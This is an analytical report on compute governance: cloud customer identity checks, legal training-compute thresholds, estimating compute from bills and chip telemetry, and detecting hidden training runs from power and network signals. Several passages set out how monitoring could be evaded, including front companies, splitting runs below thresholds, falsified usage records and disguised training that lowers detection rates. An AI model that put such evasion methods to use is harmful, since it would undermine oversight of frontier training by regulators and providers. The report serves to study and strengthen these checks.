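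The Commerce Department has not put the rule into force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed in May 2026. The two halves now stand on different legal ground. The training-run report was based on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The identity checks were based on the 2021 order, and a presidential notice of March 2026, available from GovInfo, continued the national emergency behind it. The department could therefore still finish the identification rule, but it would need a new basis for the AI reports. (US export rules issued in 2026 include customer screening of their own.)

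### Every foreign customer, or only the largest

The Commerce proposal was aimed at hackers, who can do harm from one cheap server, so it would have required light checks on a great many customers, including small accounts. Egan and Heim's scheme is aimed at frontier training, so it would require thorough checks but only on a few customers.

The department's cost estimates show how limited a universal check would be. The department assumed that each provider would open 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year and that a manager would spend about 20 minutes on each, at a cost of $39 per account. That may be enough time to compare a name with a payment card and a government list, but it is too little to trace ownership through several foreign companies.

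The department estimated that running the checks and updating the programs would cost the industry between $175,000 and $144 million a year. The range is wide because it did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate started from 25 core providers, and the high estimate added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably do not sell cloud computing.

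A check limited to frontier-scale customers could take weeks per customer and still cost little compared with the contract. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, also favoured aiming controls at the most intensive use. Providers could combine this with a basic check for all cloud customers, as Egan and Heim suggested in their 2023 paper, and reserve the full check for those above the threshold.

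Nationality is a poor filter for AI safety because an American company can also train a dangerous model, so Heim and colleagues wanted checks to cover domestic customers too. At frontier scale, checking every customer would also mean the provider doesn't have to decide whether a customer is foreign before it knows who they are.

### Shenzhen University and Amazon Web Services

These schemes need to identify customers who buy through intermediaries, as some Chinese entities have done. A Reuters review of more than 50 tender documents, carried by the Taipei Times (2024), found that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS) and reached it through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account, bought through a company called Yunda Technology, that gave it access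 to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which the United States bans from export to China. The university did not say what project the account was for.

This was legal because the export rules of the time covered the transfer of goods, software and technology, but not remote use of a chip that stayed in a foreign data centre. AWS said it complied with all applicable US laws.

The purchase was also small. Another buyer on Reuters' list, the Southern University of Science and Technology, paid 196,000 yuan for four months on a server with eight A100s. At that price, Shenzhen University's money would have bought about 24,000 chip-hours. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, so the total would be at most 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 400 times less than 10^25.

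| Type of check | What it would have found |
|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's full check | Nothing, because the purchase was far below the threshold |
| Commerce proposal, if Yunda had declared itself a reseller | The university's name, in Yunda's records, provided that Yunda did its job honestly |
| Commerce proposal, if Yunda had posed as an ordinary customer | Yunda and its owners, with perhaps a clue to the university in the internet addresses |

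Tracing beneficial owners would not have helped in the last case, because the university was Yunda's client and nothing suggests that it owned Yunda. Even if AWS had learned the university's name, it would have had no legal duty to refuse the sale, so KYC checks can help enforce a ban on certain customers but cannot replace one.

In March 2024, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China issued a much larger tender, closer to the scale that concerns Egan and Heim, to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. At 40% of their peak speed, those 4,000 chips would take almost eight months to perform 10^25 operations. A threshold check might have caught this customer. Checking the Entity List when the contract was signed would not have, because a company in Hefei fulfilled the tender by April and the Commerce Department didn't add the university to the list until May. The documents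 did not name the cloud provider, so it is unclear whether an American company was involved.

Tender documents don't reliably show what a buyer received. A vocational college in Fujian reported buying an AWS account with access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s for only 85,000 yuan. AWS said that most of the money paid for skills training and that the small portion spent on cloud services used none of the restricted chips.

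### What the experience of banks suggests

The cost of KYC in banking is discouraging. Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion to fight financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim take these figures from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so has an interest in the subject. Even if the true U.S. figure were a tenth as large, it would be far above the Commerce Department's highest cost estimate for cloud companies.

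Banks also produce more reports than investigators can easily follow up. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the US Treasury. Yet the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That estimate is old and leaves out crimes that the checks deterred, but it does not support the idea that identifying customers stops most determined criminals.

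US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. To avoid being reported, customers split their money across several days or accounts, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. A published compute threshold would create the same incentive to divide a large project into smaller ones.

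Compute differs from banking mainly in the number of customers. A bank has to find a few suspicious payments among millions, most of them small. Egan and Heim's initial threshold would have covered only a handful of models in 2023, and compute on that scale costs tens of millions of dollars. A provider that signs a contract of that size already has lawyers and sales staff dealing with the buyer, and has probably checked whether the buyer can pay. An identity check adds little to this work, and a government office could read every resulting report.

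Other differences favour the banks. A bank can see a suspicious payment, but a compute provider may know exactly who its customer is without knowing what the customer is running on its chips. Banks also have international support that compute providers lack. The Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. A customer refused by an American compute provider might go to one in a country with no KYC rule.

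Having few customers also makes each mistake more serious. A provider that misses one frontier customer may have missed the only training run that mattered, whereas a single money launderer who gets past a bank accounts for a tiny part of the total laundered. A buyer with $50 million to spend on training, especially one backed by a government, can easily afford a front company with a real office, real staff and owners whose papers are in order.

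## Measuring how much compute a customer used

A buyer with a convincing front company can pass an identity check, but it still needs thousands of accelerators to train a frontier model. The provider's systems record how many the buyer used and for how long. Those records matter because several laws set a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model's developer has legal duties.

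### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), these duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

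American thresholds are ten times higher. The federal threshold is no longer in effect, but California and New York have since passed laws that use the same figure.

| Law | Threshold | What the developer must do | Must a compute provider confirm the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | No |
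| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report serious safety incidents to the state | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework; report serious safety incidents to the state | No |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Report planned and current training runs to the federal government | No |

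The law firm Freshfields points out that the EU notice can be due before training ends. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, argues that a developer knows enough to give notice once it commits machines to the main training run, usually in the last two weeks before the run starts. The study proposes that the notice state the number and type of accelerators, the expected utilisation and the planned duration. A compute provider could confirm most of these.

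Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures from developers, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. The EU can demand documents from a developer, but Erben and colleagues think it unclear whether the EU AI Act lets it demand records from a cloud company. Another obstacle is that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for usage data and submit it as evidence.

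### The formula

The calculation needs four numbers:

compute = number of accelerators × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds in use

Utilisation is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for the result of an earlier calculation.

Nvidia's H100 has a peak rate of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training. Suppose a cluster of H100s runs for 90 days at 34% utilisation.

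1. Ninety days is 7.776 × 10^6 seconds.
2. Each chip performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.34, or about 3.36 × 10^14 FLOP/s.
3. Over the whole period, each chip therefore performs about 2.61 × 10^21 FLOP.
4. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 38,000 chips. The EU's 10^25 takes about 3,800.

In a footnote to their 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s, also for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With those inputs and the H100's published peak rate, the calculation above gives 38,000 chips, and 60,000 would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold. The footnote gives no peak rate. Changing only one input, reaching 60,000 would require a peak of about 630 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a utilisation of 22%, or a run of 57 days. Heim and colleagues may have calculated for 60 days and written 90, since a 60-day run would need about 57,000 chips,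 which rounds to 60,000, but this is only a guess.

Utilisation is the number a provider is least likely to know. Erben and colleagues cite a 2022 source for a range of 20% to 60% when training language models.

| Utilisation | H100s needed for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | Output of 38,000 H100s in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,500 | 65,000 | 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
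| 34% | 3,800 | 38,000 | 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 60% | 2,200 | 22,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100% (never reached in practice) | 1,300 | 13,000 | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

A provider that knows only the number of chips and days can't tell whether this customer passed 10^26.

The number format adds to the uncertainty. Halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak rate, so an H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10^15 operations a second in an 8-bit format. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switches to 8-bit training can therefore reach a threshold with half as many chips, and a provider that assumes the 16-bit rate will underestimate the total. When a chip runs several formats at once, Erben and colleagues advise using the rate for the smallest, even though the result may be too high.

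### Estimates from billing records

The most compute a customer could have used is the number of chip-hours on its bill multiplied by the chip's peak rate. Heim and colleagues consider billing records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, because they belong to the provider.

This upper bound is always too high. At 20% to 60% utilisation, it is 1.7 to 5 times the real figure, and more if the customer left machines idle. It can still show that most customers used less than 10^26 operations, because reaching that total in 90 days takes about 6,500 H100s even at the 8-bit peak rate, and few customers rent that many.

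For the rest, the provider can compare the bound with what the developer declared. Suppose a customer rented 38,000 H100s for 90 days and declares a single training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. That is 3% of what the machines could have done at the 16-bit rate, so the provider should ask what else the customer did with them. If the customer declares 6 × 10^25 instead, the implied utilisation is 21%, which is low but ordinary. The true figure could be 1.2 × 10^26, at 41% utilisation, and the bill would not show it. Billing records therefore expose a gross understatement but can miss a twofold one.

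Other routine records help a little. The network layout shows whether two machines could have worked on the same job. Traffic in and out of the data centre can suggest that machines elsewhere took part.

### Estimates from the hardware

A provider can narrow the range by measuring what the machines did. Heim and colleagues list several signals and say such measurements can be highly precise, but they give no error figures.

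| Signal | How it leads to a number of operations | Known error |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records at the peak rate | Chip-hours × peak rate | Overstates by 1.7 to 5 times at the usual utilisation |
| Counters on the chip | They record instructions executed and how busy the chip's cores were | No figure given; the count includes repeated calculations |
| Memory traffic | The provider converts bytes moved into operations, using a typical ratio for the kind of job | No figure given; the ratio differs between jobs |
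| Network traffic between chips | It shows which chips worked together, and so which counts to add up | No figure given; it supports the other estimates |
| Power use | The provider converts electricity into operations after calibrating on the same type of chip | No figure given; power does not rise in proportion to work done |

A chip's built-in counters come closest to measuring compute use directly. According to Ansari, an H100 already tracks floating-point operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power. But Nvidia built these counters to debug software, and anyone who can use the chip's firmware interfaces can access them. Ansari therefore considers them suitable when everyone cooperates but weak against someone who wants to cheat. Counters also can't separate two programs that share a chip, as Erben and colleagues note, so if a developer trains one model and runs another on the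 same machines, the counters give a single combined reading.

Hardware failures also make compute use harder to measure in very large clusters. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, something fails about every half hour, and the software reroutes work around the failed part. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster, because separate logs for every chip would be hard to use.

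Even an accurate count of the operations a chip performed can differ from the figure an honest developer reports. During training, a chip often calculates the same intermediate result twice because storing it would take up scarce memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes "model FLOP", the unique operations that training requires, from "hardware FLOP", which include the repeats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. EU guidelines let developers leave out such repeats. The higher count would give a provider good reason to ask questions, but it would not prove that the report was false.

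### Comparing two methods

The developer can also estimate compute without looking at the hardware. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

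This shortcut works well when its inputs are right. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a much more detailed calculation. But the provider doesn't know the inputs, and developers often keep them secret. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that developers report both estimates to the regulator, which could compare them with each other and with data from the cloud provider.

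Estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two even when everyone is honest, because outsiders usually have to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as a sign that the developer broke the rules. That test is very lenient, because the American thresholds are only ten times the EU one. A developer could pass it after training a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and reporting 9 × 10^24.

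The Commission asks for more accuracy than this. A developer must document its assumptions and report a figure that it judges, as best it can, to be accurate to within 30%. It could still report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25. No current method could show whether a run near a threshold was above or below it.

### The compute provisioning audit

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a routine check built on these estimates, which they call a compute provisioning audit. They designed it for a possible future rule under which foreign cloud companies could buy American chips only if they limited how much computing they sold to customers outside the United States. The same procedure could serve a safety threshold. It has four steps:

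1. The cloud provider collects its records of which machines each customer had, along with bills and any measurements of utilisation or power.
2. It calculates each customer's compute with the formula above. If it has no measured utilisation, it uses a standard assumption or works from power use.
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and checks the sum against the accelerator-hours on the bill.
4. Twice a year, it reports the total for each customer, with supporting records, to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to an auditor that the bureau has accredited.

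To limit the intrusion, the audit could cover only customers who use more than a set number of GPU-hours a quarter, in countries where the risk of a forbidden use is high. Avellar and Grunewald think it could start within about a year. They rate its effectiveness as "medium", meaning it gives real assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. The rating is their judgement and does not come from a trial.

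The provider performs all of these steps, including the comparison with the bills. The bureau or the auditor receives the result and can review the underlying records, but the provider supplies those records too. No system for accrediting auditors exists yet, and the bureau is short of staff and modern technology. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their proposed checks depend on documents a company could falsify.

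An auditor could check for false logs by comparing them with other records. Suppose a provider wants to hide the customer with 38,000 H100s. Over 90 days, those chips would provide 82 million chip-hours. Even at $1 per chip-hour, the provider would have $82 million in income to explain, and the customer's accounts would show a matching payment. The chips alone could draw up to 27 megawatts, which would appear on the electricity company's meter, and export filings would show roughly how many chips the provider had bought. The provider's own logs would include none of this evidence, so the audit's value depends on whether the auditor also obtains records from the customer, the electricity company and the chip seller.

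A false record of who used the machines would be harder to detect. If the provider recorded that 20 small customers had used the 38,000 chips, the electricity, the number of chips and the total income would all still match. The auditor would have to trace payments or contact the supposed customers to discover the lie. When the provider and the developer belong to the same company, there may be no payment to trace.

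On-site inspectors can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men set out dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already smuggled to China.

### One large run or many small ones

Even an accurate total does not show how the customer used the compute. A customer that used 10^26 FLOP in a quarter might have trained one model at the American threshold, ten at the EU threshold, or a hundred that no threshold covers. It might also have used most of the compute for inference, which providers need other methods to distinguish from training.

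*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives two examples of how a developer could exploit this. The 2025 paper describes a developer with its own data centre that claims to use 80% of its machines for inference and 20% for training, while the whole site works on one large run. A cloud provider might notice this from the way the machines communicate. It would have more trouble with a developer that declares several unrelated training runs, one after another, when each in fact continues the last. (Dividing a run among several providers raises further problems.)

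One response is to check whether a data centre's confirmed uses leave enough capacity for a forbidden run. The operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors confirm a sample by rerunning parts of the work. In the example of 38,000 H100s at 34% utilisation, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would need only a tenth of the machines, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the chips' time to rule it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this approach as medium in feasibility and achievable in under a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests adding sensors outside the chips so that inspectors need not rely on the chips' own counters, but the sensors would then need protection from tampering.

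Special hardware might directly measure how much compute went into a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to each accelerator. Whenever the accelerator passes on an intermediate result, its guarantee processor would attach a receipt recording how much computation had gone into that result. Tracing the receipts back to the model's random initial weights would give the total compute used to produce its final weights, even if the developer had declared the work as many separate jobs. The processors would need to track the source of each operation to avoid counting it twice.

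Nobody has built a working version of this kind of on-chip metering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and then another four years to get enough of the new chips into data centres. How much the metering would slow the chips down is unknown.

### Which steps count

The compute total for a model still depends on which work is counted toward it. Training used to consist mostly of pre-training, but developers now do much more training afterwards. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning, according to Erben and colleagues.

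As a general rule, the European Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including every calculation that directly changes the weights. It also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material that a model produces) if the data is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

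The Commission leaves out compute for testing the model, for failed experiments, and for publicly available synthetic data. It also leaves out compute for training auxiliary models, such as one that scores another model's answers, and for training a "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to teach a smaller one. A developer could therefore use far more than 10^25 FLOP on a parent model that it never sells, and then release a smaller model whose legal total falls below the threshold. The provider's figure would then be higher than the developer's, even though both were correct.

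Reinforcement learning makes these rules matter more. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times and software adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Making the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. For AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count all of it, and the Commission's rule on private synthetic data seems to lead to the same result. But the attempts are hard for a provider to recognise as training because they resemble inference.

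According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the EU treats a company that modifies another company's model as responsible for a new model if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the company can't know or estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A company could use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B without being treated as responsible for a new model, even though that is more than the threshold for an entirely new model.

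### Whether training compute still tracks capability

Measuring compute is useful for safety only if models trained with more of it are more dangerous. There is good evidence that pre-training compute is linked to capability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs produced models that predicted text better. They found a weaker link with performance across many practical tasks, and said that compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A regulator worried about one ability, such as helping to make a weapon, therefore learns little about it from the total compute used.

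Newer methods have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Training one version of Llama 3.1 405B on pairs of better and worse answers raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute already used to train the model. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute.

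Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that the thresholds have no clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues accept much of this but respond that a threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, and that no other measure available before a model's release works better. They warn that the approach would fail if developers stopped training larger models and instead improved existing ones with little additional compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but their own example of DeepSeek's later training suggests a move in that direction.

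If the aim is to find the leading models, the threshold has to rise as they use more compute. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs become ten times larger in less than two years. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, so the Commission could hardly use them to plan its staffing. But algorithms keep improving, so a regulator that wanted to keep covering models with the same capability would have to lower the threshold.

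Proposals for international agreements show little consensus on where to set compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. Under the worked example's assumptions, reaching these thresholds in 90 days would take from about 380 to 380,000 H100s. The strictest proposal would also regulate runs above 10^22 FLOP. Four H100s could reach that in 90 days, so providers would have to account for a very large number of ordinary customers.

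The AI Act also lets the Commission deal with small but dangerous models by designating a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. Compute providers could do little to help find such a model, because the bill for training it would look like the bill for any other modest job.

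## Telling training from other work

A large compute bill does not show whether the customer was training a model or running one. Workload classification means trying to tell which from outside signals, such as power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's code or data.

Heim and colleagues divide AI work into four stages: design, in which researchers try out ideas; training; enhancement, which refines a trained model on a smaller dataset; and deployment, which is mainly inference. A provider also has to set aside non-AI jobs, since accelerators can run graphics and scientific simulations too. It can ignore the vast majority of its customers' jobs because they are too small to matter.

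### Why training leaves a trace

A large training run occupies thousands of accelerators with a single calculation. The usual method repeats four steps:

1. Each group of accelerators takes a different batch of training data and passes it through the model.
2. The group works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change.
3. The groups exchange these results over the network and combine them.
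4. Every group makes the same update to the weights, and the next round begins.

During training, the chips can start a new round only when the slowest one has finished the last, so the whole cluster works in step. It draws more power while the chips calculate and less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second. Calculation takes up 55% to 80% of the cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. The load is nearly constant from hour to hour because the software repeats the same cycle continuously for weeks.

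Inference for the public has no such rhythm. Users send requests at irregular times, and the software adds and removes them at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Separate groups of machines also serve different users, so their ups and downs partly cancel out.

Training also differs from running a public service in its network traffic. Updates exchanged during training stay on the cluster's internal network. *How to Catch a GPU* describes the external traffic as modest and intermittent, such as downloads of data and uploads of saved copies, whereas a public service constantly receives questions and sends answers. A compute provider can measure both internal and external traffic because it owns the switches. An outside observer has less to go on, since a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents appears as a steady power load of about 10 megawatts, which alone does not identify it as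 an AI data centre.

None of these signs is conclusive. A developer that runs a huge set of test questions through a finished model keeps its chips steadily busy, sends little traffic outside, and may repeat the same operations in a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues list such jobs among the ordinary work that a detector could mistake for training.

### The classification procedure

Heim and colleagues outline a process that combines measurements with what customers declare:

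1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. The list may be short, because providers tend to specialise in particular chips and layouts.
2. It collects measurements from jobs whose nature it already knows, by running or simulating them on each configuration. Providers with similar hardware could share this data.
3. It sets rules, such as a minimum number of linked accelerators, or trains a machine-learning classifier. It then tests the result on the labelled data.
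4. When a customer asks for a listed configuration, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks for a declaration of the intended use. It can ask for another declaration for each very large job.
5. Software classifies each job on that configuration and compares the result with the declaration.
6. Staff investigate mismatches and cases in which the classifier's confidence is low.

Suppose a customer declares that it will use 20,000 H100s for inference, but the provider's instruments show a constant load, a pulse about once a second and hardly any outside traffic. Staff would ask the customer to explain. The workload might be a large batch of test questions, and the customer might have to prove this without showing its code. That requires other techniques.

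The simplest way to tell training from other work is to look only at what the customer orders. In 2024, a request for tens of thousands of accelerators with fast links between them was strong evidence of large-scale training, and the provider could spot it from billing data alone. This clue is probably weaker now, since inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

Collecting more detailed measurements may take providers little extra work. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, compute providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already recorded such data to tune their services.

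### Classifiers built on the MIT Supercloud data

Much of the evidence available in 2024 came from research computing centres. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released labelled data from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology cluster with 224 GPU machines, each holding two Nvidia V100s. The researchers ran 3,430 jobs themselves, each training a common neural network for images, language or graph data such as molecules. They recorded seven readings from each GPU, including how busy it was, its temperature and its power draw.

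The task was to identify which of 26 network designs a job was training, using about one minute of readings. The best of the first methods reached 93% accuracy with a minute from the middle of the job. The same family of methods reached at most 83% with the opening minute, possibly because many programs start by loading data in similar ways.

In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), Weiss, McDonald and colleagues raised the accuracy to about 95%. They divided each complete recording into 100 or 1,000 parts and gave the classifier the average or the variability of each part, so it had information about the whole job.

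Heim and colleagues cite this result in support of workload classification, but every labelled job was a training job. The 95% therefore measures how well software can distinguish one network design from another, and is not direct evidence that it can distinguish training from inference. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because Weiss and colleagues divided 19,481 GPU recordings between the training and test sets, and recordings from one job on several GPUs could have ended up in both.

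Heim and colleagues question whether these results would transfer to frontier clusters. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. They also tested few hardware configurations and scales.

Even a 5% error rate may be too high if it leads providers to report innocent customers to a regulator. Suppose a provider classifies 1,000 large jobs a month, 10 of which are frontier training. If it misclassifies 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 others, so most of its reports would be wrong.

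### Detection experiments in 2026

Three experiments in 2026 tested training detection directly, on much newer chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used measurements that Nvidia GPUs already report, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Software can read them once a second without slowing the job.

They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. The runs included training of models with up to 70 billion parameters, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. It was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training and misclassified 3.06% of other work as training.

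A provider will often have chips that were missing from the data used to build its classifier. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by leaving out one GPU model at a time, and accuracy on the missing model was at least 99.4%. Classifiers built from a single GPU model were less accurate on other models, and some built from consumer chips fell below 50% accuracy on data-centre chips. A provider would therefore want to build its classifier from examples on a wide range of hardware.

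The cutoff for classifying a job as training is adjustable. A regulator looking for secret training might accept many false alarms to catch every case, while a provider would probably set the cutoff higher to avoid wrongly flagging its customers.

This method suits a provider checking an outside customer, because the customer normally controls neither the machine's host software nor its hardware. It offers less assurance when the provider is also the developer, because a company that controls all the software could falsify the readings. In that case, Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on chips that protect and sign their own measurements.

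A probe outside the chip avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the auxiliary power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

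The update to the weights was the clearest sign of training. It depends more on memory speed than on calculation, so the chip briefly draws less power. The sensor took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy barely fell when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. Cheaper equipment might therefore be enough.

The experiment's design made the classifier's task easier. Every training recording contained at least one complete update. When a model processed several small batches before each update, the researchers chose the number of batches so that a full cycle would fit in the five-second recording. All the training runs fine-tuned existing models on a single chip, so they involved none of the communication between machines that occurs in a frontier run.

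In the November 2026 experiment, the software learned what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flagged anything that didn't match. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle, all with a small model of 168 million parameters. Without any examples of prohibited training, the software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained it.

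Kimpson then ran the software as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It detected all 188 complete episodes of training within declared inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

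The method also depends on recording the declared work properly. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor later flagged all of it, which made the mistake obvious. Recordings from a single session produced a check that flagged 29% of ordinary answer generation on other days. Other mistakes are harder to notice. One faulty setup raised no alarm on declared work but missed all 188 episodes, so a monitor that raises no alarms may be broken. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and periodically test the monitor with work they know to be training.

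Detection rates generally stayed high when researchers disguised training, but in the hardest cases they fell to 43% for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and to between 48% and 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp's. An extra test raised Gargiulo and Kulp's rates to at least 98%. Kimpson's figure of 99.9% includes disguised training, but nobody adapted those disguises to defeat his monitor.

The methods may also give conflicting results on honest work. Kimpson tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on his own recordings of prompt reading. One misclassified 2.4% of the windows as training, and the other misclassified all of them. The second version had been trained on examples of disguised training as well as ordinary jobs, so a provider that makes its classifier harder to fool may also wrongly flag more honest customers.

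### False alarms across a cluster

The rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours came from a single chip. If each of 10,000 separately monitored accelerators had the same rate, there would be about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or roughly one every three seconds, which is far more than any team could investigate.

The estimate is also very uncertain because 8.35 of the 8.8 hours were idle time, and the one alarm occurred during that time. Kimpson monitored declared inference for only 0.475 hours without an alarm, so the alarm rate during inference could still be quite high.

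| Declared work monitored | Alarms observed | Alarms an hour for 10,000 accelerators at the observed rate | At the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, 8.35 hours | 1 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Inference, 0.475 hours | 0 | 0 | 63,000 |

False flags are also a problem with ordinary telemetry. If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of separate 30-second windows, each accelerator would produce 3.7 false flags an hour, and 10,000 would produce about 37,000. The errors might be concentrated in a few unusual jobs. Staff would then have fewer cases to investigate, but they would repeatedly suspect the same customers.

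Pooling signals from many chips could reduce these false alarms, because a frontier run involves thousands of accelerators at once while a chance error may involve only one. If each of the 1,100 hourly alarms lasted ten seconds, an average of about three accelerators would be triggering alarms at any moment. If the errors were independent, the chance of 20 doing so at once would be less than one in a billion. A provider could therefore wait for 20 simultaneous alarms and still notice a run on 3,800 H100s, the number needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 34% utilisation.

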